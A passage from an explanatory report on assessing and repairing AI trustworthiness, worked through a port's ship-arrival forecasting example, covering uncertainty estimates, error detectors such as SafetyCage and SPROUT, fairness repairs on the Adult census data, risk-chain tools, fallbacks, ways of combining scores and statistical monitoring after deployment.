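The port would meet its target even though its sets were wrong more than half the time for the ships that can run aground. If the port can name the groups in advance, Angelopoulos and colleagues' remedy is to compute a separate cut-off for each one. Each group then needs its own calibration data. With a 10% target, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases gets an infinite cut-off, so the system returns every possible answer.

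No method can extend this remedy to every individual case. When the inputs vary continuously, a procedure that guaranteed 90% coverage for each exact input, whatever the data looked like, would have to return an infinitely wide interval at least 90% of the time. This is because the true pattern might spike at exactly this ship's speed and position, and a finite set of past ships would almost certainly not reveal the spike.

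A planner could also misread the guarantee as applying to definite answers alone. Suppose a weaker model returns both answers for 40 ships in 100. Those sets always contain the truth, so if overall coverage is 90%, all ten misses fall among the 60 ships with a single answer, and about 17% of those answers are wrong. A port that wants to limit errors among the answers it acts on should control that error rate directly, as *Learn then Test* does.

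### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Confidence scores are least dependable when a case is unlike anything in the training data. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a common kind of neural network almost always gives high-confidence predictions far from its training data. A model used at a port and trained on container ships might therefore give a prediction about a towed oil platform with 99% confidence.

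Detectors of unfamiliar inputs assess the case rather than the model's answer. One method measures the distance from the new case to its nearest neighbours in the training data and rejects the case if the distance is too large. Others measure how unusual each feature is, which also helps to explain the warning. In *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues describe a heart patient for whom a model made a wrong prediction. An outlier detector attributed the patient's unusual score mainly to age, which was beyond the 99% cut-off.

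But a system can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) study cameras that can miss pedestrians or workers without warning, and point out that detectors of unfamiliar inputs do not directly predict such failures. At the port, the arrival time of a ship on its first visit may be easy to forecast in calm weather, while a ferry that has called every day for years may be late because its crew has gone on strike.

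The ferry is the harder case because its speed, position and route look normal but no longer predict its arrival as they used to. A detector that examines only the inputs cannot find this kind of distribution shift. The port would notice it only by comparing forecasts with actual arrivals, after some ships had already been late.

### SafetyCage and other detectors of wrong answers

A misclassification detector tries to predict errors directly. It learns from cases with known answers and flags new predictions that resemble past mistakes. SafetyCage is a set of such detectors from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, which contributes them to THEMIS 5.0. In *SafetyCage*, Johnsen and Remonato (2024) tested the first version on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and found it effective when the underlying classifier was well trained.

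*SPARDACUS SafetyCage* (Johnsen, Remonato and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for neural networks that pass information forward through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer produces a number, its activation. For each class and layer, the method records the activations for correct and wrong predictions, then looks for a weighted combination of activations that separates the two groups as much as possible. It measures separation by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. When the network makes a new prediction, the method computes the same combination, calculates p-values from the recorded distributions, and uses them to confirm or reject the predicted class.

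The researchers tested SPARDACUS on one classifier that performed well and one that performed badly, using different datasets. It did about as well as two leading methods. Unlike them, it can use hidden layers, but this did not necessarily help, because the output layer was the most informative for the models and data they chose. A port whose supplier reveals only the final probabilities might therefore lose little by not having access to the hidden layers.

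In a later demonstration, Johnsen and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST that read 97% of 1,000 test digits correctly, and SPARDACUS flagged 2.6% of the digits. The Matthews correlation coefficient between the flags and the actual errors was 0.48, where 1 means perfect detection and 0 means no better than chance. These figures imply that SPARDACUS caught about 14 of the 30 errors, missed 16 and raised about 12 false alarms. Accuracy on the unflagged digits would be about 98.4%, a modest improvement on 97%.

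The other two demonstrations used simpler detectors that need only the model's output probabilities. On heart disease data, where the model was 85% accurate, the detector DOCTOR flagged 30 patients, or 13% of the test set. It correctly classified 87% of predictions as right or wrong, but a detector that never flagged anybody would have scored 85%. Its correlation of 0.45 is more informative, and the figures together imply that it caught about half the errors. For film reviews, a threshold on the highest probability achieved a correlation of 0.38.

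Such results may arise partly because the detector has too few mistakes to learn from. A digit reader that is 97% accurate makes only about 30 errors on 1,000 images, or three per digit, and a better model would give its detector even fewer. The choice of cut-off is also a problem, because Johnsen and colleagues choose the one that maximises the Matthews coefficient, which does not take costs into account. At the port, the cut-off would be the same for an ordinary berth and a deep one, although an error at the deep berth costs 40 times as much.

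De Cauwer reports a precision of 77% for SafetyCage, meaning that 77% of the predictions it flagged were wrong. A doctor also needs to know its recall, the share of all wrong predictions that it flags. A detector that flagged 13 predictions, ten of which were wrong, would have 77% precision even if it had missed a hundred other errors.

Combining several signals can work much better. SPROUT, the monitor that Khokhar and colleagues built, computes up to nine kinds of uncertainty measure, including the classifier's confidence, its agreement with other classifiers and how unusual the input is. A second model, trained on past errors, then decides whether to reject the prediction. On one network-security dataset, a simple classifier got 22.6% of its predictions wrong. SPROUT rejected the same share of predictions, and none of the rest were wrong. On photographs of food, it cut another classifier's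 errors from 16.7% of all images to 3.3%.

SPROUT worked less well on some datasets. It removed few errors on photographs of flowers and facial expressions, and on another security dataset many of the predictions it rejected were correct. It also made classification four to five times slower. Its decisions depended most on whether other classifiers agreed with the prediction, and generally much less on how unusual the input was. That ranking may not hold in use, because the researchers trained and tested each classifier on parts of the same dataset, so the tests contained few truly unfamiliar cases.

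### Uncertainty in language models

A language model can give a fluent answer to almost any question, and a confident tone is poor evidence that the answer is right. Developers can ask the model how confident it is, compare several of its answers, or check an answer against something outside the model.

A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, since it takes one more question, but its usefulness varies greatly between models. On the GAIA tasks, GPT-5.5's confidence separated successes from failures fairly well, while the most accurate agent's confidence did barely better than chance. A team that changes models therefore has to test this signal again, even if the new model is more accurate.

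Checking whether samples agree takes more computation, because the model has to answer the same question several times. Software can then group answers that mean the same thing and treat disagreement as a warning. This works for errors that vary from run to run, like those of the imaginary agent B. If B's wrong answers differ and five runs agree, the answer is almost certainly right. But agent A, which always fails the same tasks, may give the same wrong answer every time, in which case this check would miss the error.

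Real agents fall between these extremes. They often fail to repeat a success, so disagreement between runs should reveal some of their errors. When an agent keeps failing, disagreement would trigger a warning only if its wrong answers differ. The consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues used does not show whether they differ, because it records only success or failure.

Rewording the question can expose answers that depend on superficial details. In a demonstration by Johnsen and colleagues, the language model RoBERTa wrongly classified a hostile film review as positive. A second model paraphrased the review ten times, and RoBERTa classified seven of the paraphrases as negative. The result is suggestive, but the one paraphrase shown in the paper condenses the review and moves its harshest judgement to the front, which may simply have made it easier to classify.

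Using different models instead of repeated samples does not guarantee independent errors. In *Taxi*, four agents judged whether security warnings were real flaws or false alarms, and they shared some errors. With only two possible verdicts, the agents agreed whenever all four were wrong, so a rule that trusted unanimous verdicts would have accepted every error they all made.

Developers can also train a model to abstain. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) trained a small language model to answer "yes", "no", or "TBD" when the evidence is insufficient. For example, if a report says only that a manager approved one new project, the model should answer "TBD" when asked whether she approved them all. On 44,597 test cases, the model was 82.6% accurate. When it withheld its least certain 10% of answers, its average F1 score rose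 from 0.825 to 0.863. Three ways of measuring uncertainty gave almost identical results.

The remaining errors show the limits of learned abstention. Of the 14,064 cases in which the right response was "TBD", the model answered "yes" or "no" in 2,872, or about 20%. When it wrongly answered "yes", its average confidence was 74%. In one case, a text called a man clever but did not mention his age, and the model answered with 71.5% confidence that he was not old. Chandrasekaran tested the model on data of the same kind as its training data and warns that each new field needs its own calibration and validation.

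Stated confidence, repeated sampling and learned abstention all depend on what the model has learned. If its training data contained a false depth for one of the port's berths, it could repeat the figure in every sample and report high confidence each time. The same can happen if the model learned the correct depth before the harbour silted up, because it has no internal sign that the figure is out of date.

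An external check can catch such an error because it uses different information. The port could look up the depth in its latest survey or run its berth-checking program. The check depends on the accuracy of its source, so checking against an outdated survey would miss the same mistake. It also covers only what it was designed to examine. The berth-checking program would block a dangerous assignment however confident the model was, but it would not detect that the ship was going to arrive six hours late, which the planner might have to learn by telephoning the captain.

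## How are weaknesses repaired when the desired properties conflict?

A warning or an external check can stop people from acting on a wrong answer, but it doesn't change the system. To repair the system itself, engineers find a weakness, change something and test again, including the properties that were satisfactory before. Suppose the port retrains its model with extra weight on storm days. Accuracy in storms rises from 78% to 84%, but accuracy in calm weather falls from 89.1% to 87%. Only one ship in ten arrives in a storm, so overall accuracy drops from 88% to 86.7%. The new version is better only if an error in a storm does more than about three times as much harm as one in calm weather.

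### The Trustworthiness Optimisation Process

In *Trustworthiness Optimisation Process*, Fikardos, Lepenioti and colleagues (2025) turn this loop into a four-stage procedure: Identify, Assess, Explore and Enhance. They developed it within THEMIS 5.0 and revised it after consulting 22 experts in fields such as AI, law and risk management.

In the Identify stage, people from across the organisation record what they know about the system on four kinds of card. Data cards and model cards were already common in AI development. The researchers added the method card, which describes possible repairs.

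| Card | What it records | What the port might write |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Purpose, requirements, risks, people involved | Predict late ships 24 hours ahead; treat all shipping lines alike |
| Data | Origin, processing and limits of a dataset | Two years of arrivals, with few storms |
| Model | Type, training, metrics and known shortcomings | Weak on ships making their first visit |
| Method | How a repair works, what it needs and what it may damage | Extra weight on storm days; may reduce accuracy in calm weather |

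In the Assess stage, engineers measure the system and feed the results into a risk model, which estimates how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. The risk model is necessary because the same accuracy can pose a small risk at an ordinary berth and a large one at a deep berth.

During Explore, the team selects the method cards that suit the system's current stage of development, tries the repairs in a test environment and repeats the assessment for each. The team can test every combination of a few methods, but ten methods already allow 1,023 combinations, so a larger collection needs a search that skips most of them. The team then discards any repair that breaks a requirement and ranks the rest.

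In the Enhance stage, human supervisors choose a repair, engineers install it, and the team updates the cards and keeps monitoring the system. If performance changes or users ask for something new, the process starts again.

The procedure gives an organisation a record of which repairs it tried and why it chose one over another. The procedure cannot find a weakness that nobody thought to measure, and the method cards limit which repairs the team considers.

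### A bank that predicts income

To demonstrate the process, Fikardos and colleagues imagined a bank that wants to predict whether a client earns more than $50,000 a year and must check its predictions for bias between men and women. They used the Adult dataset, drawn from a 1994 US census survey, and logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability. They took the metrics and repairs from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit.

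They ran the process at three stages of the system's life. At the design stage, the bank has data but no model, so it can repair only the data. At the development stage, it can also change how the model learns. At deployment, it can adjust the model's outputs as well. The table shows the unrepaired model and six of the eight repairs.

| Version | Balanced accuracy | Women's rate minus men's | Women's rate ÷ men's | Gap in correct "yes" answers |
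|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Above 0.7 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Unrepaired | 0.744 | −0.358 | 0.28 | −0.377 |
| Reweighting | 0.713 | −0.071 | 0.78 | 0.029 |
| Optimised pre-processing | 0.715 | −0.096 | 0.72 | −0.008 |
| Disparate impact remover | 0.726 | −0.038 | 0.90 | 0.064 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.664 | −0.210 | 0 | −0.460 |
| Rejection option classification | 0.714 | −0.040 | 0.91 | 0.041 |
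| Calibrated equalised odds | 0.500 | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

"Rate" means the share of a group that the model predicts to earn more than $50,000. The last column compares how often the model correctly identifies women and men who earn that much. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for people above the threshold and the accuracy for people below it. The article prints the formula for ordinary accuracy, but its results match only balanced accuracy. A program that always predicted earnings of $50,000 or less would have an ordinary accuracy of about 0.76 on this data but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

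Calibrated equalised odds produced a program that never predicted a high income for anyone. It therefore treated men and women identically and scored perfectly on two of the fairness measures. Adversarial debiasing, which trains the model against a second model that is trained to predict a person's sex from the first model's predictions, widened the gap between men and women in correct "yes" answers.

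The disparate impact remover did much better. The unrepaired model predicted a high income for about 50% of men and 14% of women (calculated from the difference and ratio of the two rates). After the repair, the figures were about 37% and 33%, and balanced accuracy fell by only 1.8 percentage points.

But the bank might have rejected the disparate impact remover at the design stage, before there was a model to test. In the data, the share of women with a high income was 19 percentage points below the share of men (another table in the article puts the gap at 15 points). Reweighting, which makes some records count for more than others, closed the gap completely, while the disparate impact remover left it at 20 points. Fikardos and colleagues therefore call reweighting the clear choice at that stage. In the model's predictions, however, the disparate impact remover left the smaller gap. It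 edits the characteristics from which the model learns rather than the recorded incomes, so measuring those incomes cannot show its effect.

The small loss of accuracy also hides a problem. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that only about 11% of American women earned more than $50,000 in 1994. If the repaired model predicts a high income for 33% of women, at least two-thirds of those predictions are wrong. A bank that used them to set credit limits might lend many women more than they could repay. Equal rates are a sensible aim when a model is used to allocate something people want, such as job interviews, but they are harder to defend when it is used to estimate a fact about someone.

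To choose among the acceptable repairs, the researchers used VIKOR, a ranking method that balances an option's total shortfall against its worst single shortfall. With equal weights on all six metrics, the disparate impact remover ranked first. With 80% of the weight on accuracy, the unrepaired model ranked first, although it breaks all four fairness requirements. This could happen because the researchers excluded repairs that broke the requirements but left the unrepaired model in the comparison. An organisation that sets such requirements should also apply them to the unrepaired model.

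Equal weights were not neutral either. Five of the six metrics measure some form of fairness, so together they received 83% of the weight.

### What 1994 census data cannot show

Fikardos and colleagues acknowledge that their systems were hypothetical and that they covered only fairness and did not use a full risk model. The demonstration shows that a team can carry out the steps, but not that the result harms fewer people, because nobody applied for a loan and the dataset doesn't record what happened to anyone afterwards. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) calls the prediction task contrived and notes that people tend to under-report their income in household surveys.

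The $50,000 threshold, well above the 1994 median income of $26,000, also affects the results. Ding and colleagues traced the dataset back to its census source, recovered the exact incomes and repeated common fairness repairs with thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000. The repairs reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000. The small loss in the bank example may therefore be partly due to the threshold the dataset's creators chose in the 1990s.

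The age of the data may matter less than one would expect. Using newer census data, Ding and colleagues found that fairness measures were more stable over time than accuracy. But the effect of the same repair varied greatly between US states, and a model trained in one state could become more or less fair in another. A bank or a port would therefore have to test each repair on its own data.

THEMIS 5.0 planned to pilot this at a port, a hospital and a media organisation. According to CORDIS, the project had prototypes of its main software by March 2025 but had not yet started the pilots.

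### Tracing a fault to a harm

The bank example also skipped the step that connects a measurement to a harm. THEMIS 5.0 bases this step on Spyderisk, a University of Southampton risk-assessment tool built for cybersecurity. Senior and Taylor are extending it to AI and describe how in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments* (2025).

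A user first draws the system as a set of assets, such as data, software, computers and people, and marks how they are connected. Spyderisk compares the drawing with a library of threats. Each entry in the library specifies which assets must be present, which failure triggers the threat and what the consequence is. The consequence of one threat can trigger another, so the tool can assemble chains that nobody entered as a whole. Senior and Taylor give one that begins with bad training data. At the port, it might run as follows:

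1. A clock fault makes the recorded arrival times an hour late, so the training data are wrong.
2. The training algorithm learns from these records and becomes unreliable.
3. It produces wrong model parameters, the numbers that determine the model's predictions.
4. The model becomes unreliable.
5. Its predictions are inaccurate, and punctual ships lose their berths.

The user states how far each component can be trusted at the start, and the tool passes likelihoods along the chains until none rises further. The user also rates how serious each consequence would be, which determines the level of risk. The tool then suggests controls. In this chain, validating the model would break the link before the last step if it revealed that the parameters were wrong. The port would still have to check how it validates the model, because the model would pass if the test records came from the same faulty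 clock.

Such a map helps a team decide where to repair the system. Without it, the port might spend months improving the training algorithm when the fault is in a clock. But the tool can find only threats in its library, and the likelihoods depend on the user's initial assumptions. As Senior and Taylor describe the calculation, a threat's likelihood rises only when a new cause is more likely than the current one. Several moderately likely causes would therefore raise the likelihood no more than one would, although together they make the harm more likely.

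The evidence that the method works comes from cybersecurity. *Automated Knowledge Based Cybersecurity Risk Assessment of Cyber Physical Systems* (Phillips, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) modelled an attack on a steel mill that others had already analysed. Given reasonable assumptions about the mill's defences, the shortest of the most likely attack paths matched the published account. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single case with a known answer. The extension to AI is at an early stage and covers only accuracy and fairness.

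### Limiting harm without improving the model

Sometimes no repair is good enough, or the port has too little data to tell whether one is. The port can still reduce the harm by changing where it uses the model and what happens when the model is not in use.

An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a system may operate. The idea comes from automated driving, where it might limit a car to motorways in daylight. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) proposes using it for high-risk AI in general, throughout a system's life, with explicit restrictions on use. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) likewise treats a defined zone of safe operation, including what the system may not do, as one dimension of trust in medical AI.

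People set the limits of a restricted domain in advance, using conditions they can observe, whereas abstention depends on the model's confidence. The port might use the model only when winds are below a certain speed, ship positions are less than ten minutes old and the ship types are well represented in the training data. The restriction works only if software enforces it or planners reliably notice when conditions change. Restricting the domain also makes testing easier, as with the deep-berth forecasts that the port could use in calm weather.

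A fallback controller is a simpler procedure that makes the decisions when the main system fails or leaves its permitted conditions. The port's fallback could ignore the forecasts and reserve every berth for longer than usual. Suppose this costs €800 per ship in idle berths, whatever the weather. A wrong forecast at an ordinary berth costs €5,000, so the model's errors cost on average €545 per ship in calm weather (10.9% × €5,000) and €1,100 in storms (22% × €5,000).

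| Policy | Average cost per ship |
|---|---|
| Always use the model | About €600 |
| Always use the fallback | €800 |
| Model in calm weather, fallback in storms | About €570 |

The fallback is worse than the model on average, but it is worth having because it is better in the conditions where the port uses it. It is also a short rule, which engineers can check far more thoroughly than a trained model.

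Fallbacks can also fail. If the model and the fallback both depend on the same feed of ship positions, a fault in that feed can disable both. The switch between them also needs testing, since the fallback won't start if the switch fails to detect a storm. In gusty weather, the port might change procedures every few minutes and disrupt the schedule each time. It could avoid this by returning to the model only after, say, two hours of calm. The port also needs a plan for ships already on their way to a berth when the storm begins.

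### Should several scores become one?

After the repairs, the port may have several versions of its system, each with different strengths. Suppose an uneven system scores 0.95 for accuracy, 0.90 for robustness and 0.40 for fairness, while an even system scores 0.75 for all three. The common ways of comparing the two systems give different results.

| Method | Uneven system | Even system | Preferred |
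|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 0.75 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.825 | 0.75 | Uneven |
| Weights of 30%, 20% and 50% | 0.665 | 0.75 | Even |
| TOPSIS with equal weights | 0.42 | 0.58 | Even |
| Minimum of 0.5 on each dimension | Fails | Passes | Even |
| Pareto comparison | Not dominated | Not dominated | Neither |

A weighted average lets a high score compensate for a low one. If fairness has less than a third of the weight and accuracy and robustness share the rest equally, the uneven system wins. A supplier who sets the weights can therefore often determine which system wins. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, add that a weighted sum assumes the dimensions are independent, which they often are not. In the bank example, one metric was the difference between two rates and another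 was their ratio, so they partly counted the same thing twice.

Mattioli and colleagues suggest the Choquet integral, which can account for such overlaps by weighting every combination of dimensions as well as each one alone. But someone has to supply those weights, and while three dimensions require only six, ten require 1,022, far more than a port planner could be expected to provide.

The scores also need a common scale, and choosing it affects the result much as choosing weights does. Suppose ships of small lines wait 30 minutes longer than ships of large ones. If the port gives a score of 1 for no difference and 0 for an hour's difference, its fairness score is 0.5. If it gives 0 for a two-hour difference instead, the score is 0.75.

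TOPSIS ranks each option by how close it is to an imaginary ideal that combines the best score on every dimension, and how far it is from an imaginary worst case. The closeness score is

distance from the worst ÷ (distance from the worst + distance from the ideal).

The ideal is (0.95, 0.90, 0.75) and the worst case is (0.75, 0.75, 0.40). The scores already share a scale, so the usual rescaling is omitted. The uneven system is 0.25 from the worst case and 0.35 from the ideal, for a score of 0.42. The even system wins because squaring the differences makes one large gap count for more than two small ones. TOPSIS still needs weights, and its scores depend on which options are compared. Adding a much weaker third system with scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 would raise the uneven system's score to 0.75 and the even system's to 0.77, although neither system had changed.

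Under minimum thresholds, strength in one property cannot make up for falling below the minimum in another. Thresholds suit requirements that nobody should be able to trade away, such as the accuracy limit for deep berths. But chance can decide whether a system near a threshold passes, and more than one system may pass every threshold, or none may. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (2025) combines thresholds with a search for the best achievable levels of risk among solutions that satisfy every ethical requirement.

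Pareto comparison avoids both weights and thresholds. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one, and the port can discard any system that another dominates. This rule is hard to object to, but it often leaves many systems to choose from. When Steinle applied it to two sets of language models from 2023 and 2024, 11 of 21 remained in one set and 7 of 8 in the other. It can also keep useless systems. In the bank example, no other version dominates the version that predicts a high income for nobody, because none can beat its perfect scores for equal treatment.

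### Preference-based scores or a profile

Steinle argues that people have to choose a model, so a method should help them reach a single answer that reflects what they value. When developers compare systems one dimension at a time, they can always declare that their own model's strengths outweigh its weaknesses. Steinle cites developers who called their intrusion detector the most dependable. It performed best, and they judged it simple enough even though several rivals were simpler.

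Experts often find it hard to give exact weights, so Steinle's method, preference sampling, draws many sets of weights at random. Users can make the draws favour the dimensions they care about, and narrow the range if they are confident. A system's score is the share of draws in which it has the highest weighted average. With no preference between dimensions, the uneven system would score about 55% and the even one 45%. These figures are easier to interpret than a tie at 0.75, because they show that the choice depends almost entirely on the weights.

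The method's rankings change with users' priorities. In one of Steinle's sets, GPT-4 came first when robustness had most of the weight, and Llama 2 came first when all dimensions counted equally. But only the winner of each draw gets credit, which penalises good all-rounders. Among the 21 models, the one with the second-highest average won practically no draws, while the one ranked 17th won almost 10% because it did unusually well on fairness. Steinle acknowledges that the method may undervalue models that often finish second, and that a model's score can depend on which other models are compared.

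Steinle also found that about half the models left by Pareto comparison never won a draw, even in 100 million attempts, and concludes that they should not count as trustworthy, but that does not follow. Suppose one specialist system scores 0.95 on accuracy and 0.45 on robustness, another scores the reverse, and an all-rounder scores 0.68 on both. One of the specialists will have a weighted average of at least 0.70 whatever the weights, so the all-rounder never wins. Yet it is the only system that a port requiring at least 0.6 on both dimensions could accept.

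The alternative is to report the profile and leave the weighing to whoever makes the decision. Mattioli and colleagues point out that trustworthiness cannot be measured in the metrologist's strict sense, because there is no reference quantity to compare it with, as there is for length. A single figure can therefore look more precise than it is. Whoever combines the scores into that figure also imposes their own priorities on everyone who reads it. A small shipping line and a port authority may agree on all three scores of the uneven system and still reasonably disagree about whether to use it.

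A profile doesn't remove the need for judgement. Anyone who picks a system from eight columns of figures has weighed them somehow, and nobody else can check how. The port could publish the profile and first apply its minimum thresholds to both the existing system and the repaired versions. It could then use preference sampling on the systems that remain to test how much the weights matter. If one system comes first in 95% of draws across the range of weights that planners and shipping lines consider reasonable, they have little to argue about. If the draws split 55 to 45 between two systems, more calculation won't settle the matter, and the port authority has to decide whose priorities should prevail and explain its decision to the others.

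## How is a deployed system monitored as its surroundings and software change?

Test results start to go out of date as soon as the port authority puts a version of its system into use, because ships, weather, working habits and the software all change. Monitoring compares the system in use with a stated baseline, usually its condition when it passed its tests, so staff can act before the port has relied on bad forecasts for months.

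### Four kinds of change

The inputs may change while their relationship to the outcomes stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. If the port begins to receive car carriers, the model has to make forecasts for ships that were rare in its training data. Its accuracy falls only if its forecasts for such ships are poor.

The relation between inputs and outcomes may also change, which is known as concept drift. Suppose a ship 360 nautical miles from port and sailing at 15 knots used to arrive in 24 hours. Then the shipping lines tell their captains to slow down near the port to save fuel, and the same trip takes 28 hours. A forecast of 24 hours, based on the same position and speed, is now wrong.

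Users can change their behaviour too. Planners may stop checking proposals after a good first year, or captains may learn that they lose their berth if they are forecast to be late and start reporting overly optimistic arrival times. Finally, engineers change the system when they retrain the model, move an alert threshold or replace software the model depends on.

The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Retraining on recent records can help if ships have become slower, but it won't make planners start checking again.

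### What the port can see before the ships arrive

Some signals are available immediately, whereas accuracy has to wait for the true outcome.

| Signal | When the port has it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or delayed ship positions | Within minutes | Wrong values that look normal |
| Mix of ship types, speeds and weather | Within days | A change in what those inputs mean |
| Share of ships forecast to be late | Daily | Errors that cancel out |
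| Share of proposals the planner changes | Daily | Whether the planner or the model was right |
| Actual arrival times | A day or more after the forecast | Effects of the port's own actions |

The port learns within about a day whether a forecast was right, but a hospital must wait a year to score a model that predicts admissions over the next year. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore separates detecting shifts in the data from monitoring performance, and proposes treating both as statistical tests that compare samples from before and after deployment.

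A shift in a model's inputs doesn't show that its predictions have got worse. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, that estimated patients' risk of going into hospital. Nurses used the estimates to decide how soon to follow up people with chronic illnesses. In mid-2023, monitoring software detected a shift in the values of one of the model's inputs, a blood test for lactate dehydrogenase. The researchers then reran the model at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shift. The shift apparently didn't matter much for this model, but the researchers note that it could have affected the final score if the model had given the test more weight.

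Monitoring many inputs also produces false alarms. If the port tested 50 independent inputs every day at the usual 5% significance level, it would get at least one false alarm on about 92% of days. To reduce false alarms, it could use a stricter significance level and focus on the inputs that most affect the forecasts.

A faulty baseline causes the opposite problem, because the comparison then raises no alarm. *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and concluded that faults in the source or handling of data can become part of the training baseline, where they are hard to detect in operation. For example, a port clock that was already wrong during training would produce no shift to detect. In one simulation cited in the review, a sensor on a hydraulic system drifted gradually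 while the model continued to learn from its readings, and the model's recall fell from 91.1% to 78.3%.

### When acting on a forecast hides whether it was right

Even true outcomes can mislead, because people act on predictions. Suppose the model flags 100 ships as late, and 60 of them would be late if nobody did anything. The planner telephones every captain, and 30 of those 60 ships speed up and arrive on time. Only 30 of the 100 flagged ships are then recorded as late, so the model's precision appears to be 30% instead of 60%, and it would appear even lower if the calls had been more effective.

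Retraining on these records would make matters worse. The model would learn that such ships are usually punctual and stop flagging them, the planner would stop calling, and the ships would be late again. A warning can also cause the delay it predicts. If the port gives a flagged ship's berth to another vessel, the captain has no reason to hurry and may arrive late.

The port should therefore record what the planner did as well as what the model predicted. At ordinary berths, it could also skip the call for one flagged ship in ten, chosen at random, and use those ships to estimate how often the warnings are right. A hospital can't test an alert by withholding antibiotics from a patient it believes has sepsis, but it might introduce the alerts on different wards at different times, in random order, and compare the results.

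### A test that allows repeated checking

Once outcomes arrive, staff will want to check them every day, but an ordinary significance test assumes that they decide in advance when to look. If they ran one at the 5% level after every ship and stopped at the first significant result, they would eventually raise an alarm even if nothing had changed. A sequential test avoids this problem because it accounts for repeated checks.

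Suppose the port acts only on forecasts with at least 90% confidence, which cover about 13 ships a day, and the planner handles the rest. The port has promised that at most 5% of these forecasts will be wrong, and it fears a rate of 10%. The evidence starts at 1. A wrong forecast is twice as likely at the feared rate as at the promised one, so each failure multiplies the evidence by 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = 2. Each success multiplies it by 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.947. After n forecasts with k failures,

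evidence = 2ᵏ × 0.947ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Ten failures in 60 forecasts give about 69, and three give about 0.4. The port raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20.

The threshold of 20 keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%, no matter how often or how long staff check. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the evidence behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with €1 and plays a fair game without borrowing. He can't gain on average, so his chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20. If the true rate is below 5%, the average multiplier is below 1 and false alarms are even less likely.

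This guarantee has several conditions:

- The port chooses the two rates and the threshold before it sees the data.
- It counts every eligible forecast, and it records the outcomes correctly.
- Whatever has happened so far, the chance that the next forecast is wrong is at most 5% as long as the system keeps its promise.

Storms violate the last condition. Five wrong forecasts in one stormy afternoon would multiply the evidence by 32, which could set off the alarm even if the year's failure rate was well below 5%. Pan and colleagues also warn about dependence in streams of operational data. The port could set a separate promise for storms, or treat each day as a single case that fails if more than a set number of forecasts are wrong.

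The lack of an alarm is weaker evidence that the port is keeping its promise than it may seem. If the failure rate is 10% from the start, the alarm takes about 160 forecasts on average, or 12 days. If the rate is 7%, the port is breaking its promise, but the test's evidence against the promise tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. A long period of good performance also delays detection. After 1,000 forecasts with a failure rate of 3.4%, that evidence would be below one trillionth, and if the rate then jumped to 10%, the alarm would take almost four months.

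A common solution is to reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test then detects a jump to 10% after about 110 forecasts, but it loses its lifetime guarantee. At a constant failure rate of 5%, it would raise a false alarm about once every 1,300 forecasts, or every 100 days. That is tolerable if each alarm takes an hour of an engineer's time, but it might not be if each one shuts down the system.

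The method is too slow for the deep berths, where only two ships arrive each day. If the port has promised a failure rate of 0.5% there and fears the rate is 1%, detecting the higher rate would take more than two years on average. The port would do better to investigate every wrong forecast at those berths, as well as near misses, such as a ship that the berth-checking program stopped at the last moment.

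### Margins, drift and named responsibilities

A failure rate covers only one part of a trustworthiness profile. Ferrario proposes a procedure for tracking the whole profile and the level that the port derives from it. People define the measurements and label examples at the design stage, then monitor the system in use, reassess it when necessary and report the results. Two diagnostics help them notice problems before the level changes. The boundary margin is how far the profile is from the nearest point at which the level would change, and profile drift is how far the measurements have moved.

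In this invented example, the port's ordinary berths show why it needs to monitor both level and profile drift. The level is "acceptable" if accuracy is at least 80% and storm accuracy is at least 70%. Profile drift is the sum of the absolute changes since deployment.

| Time | Accuracy | Storm accuracy | Smallest margin | Profile drift | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 88% | 78% | 8 points | 0 | Acceptable |
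| 3 months | 86% | 75% | 5 points | 5 points | Acceptable |
| 6 months | 90% | 71% | 1 point | 9 points | Acceptable |
| 9 months | 89% | 69% | Crossed | 10 points | Needs review |

After six months, overall accuracy is the highest so far and the level has not changed, but the margin has almost disappeared. A system that started at 81% and 71% would have had a one-point margin from the first day, without any drift. It would need a better model or closer monitoring rather than a search for what had changed.

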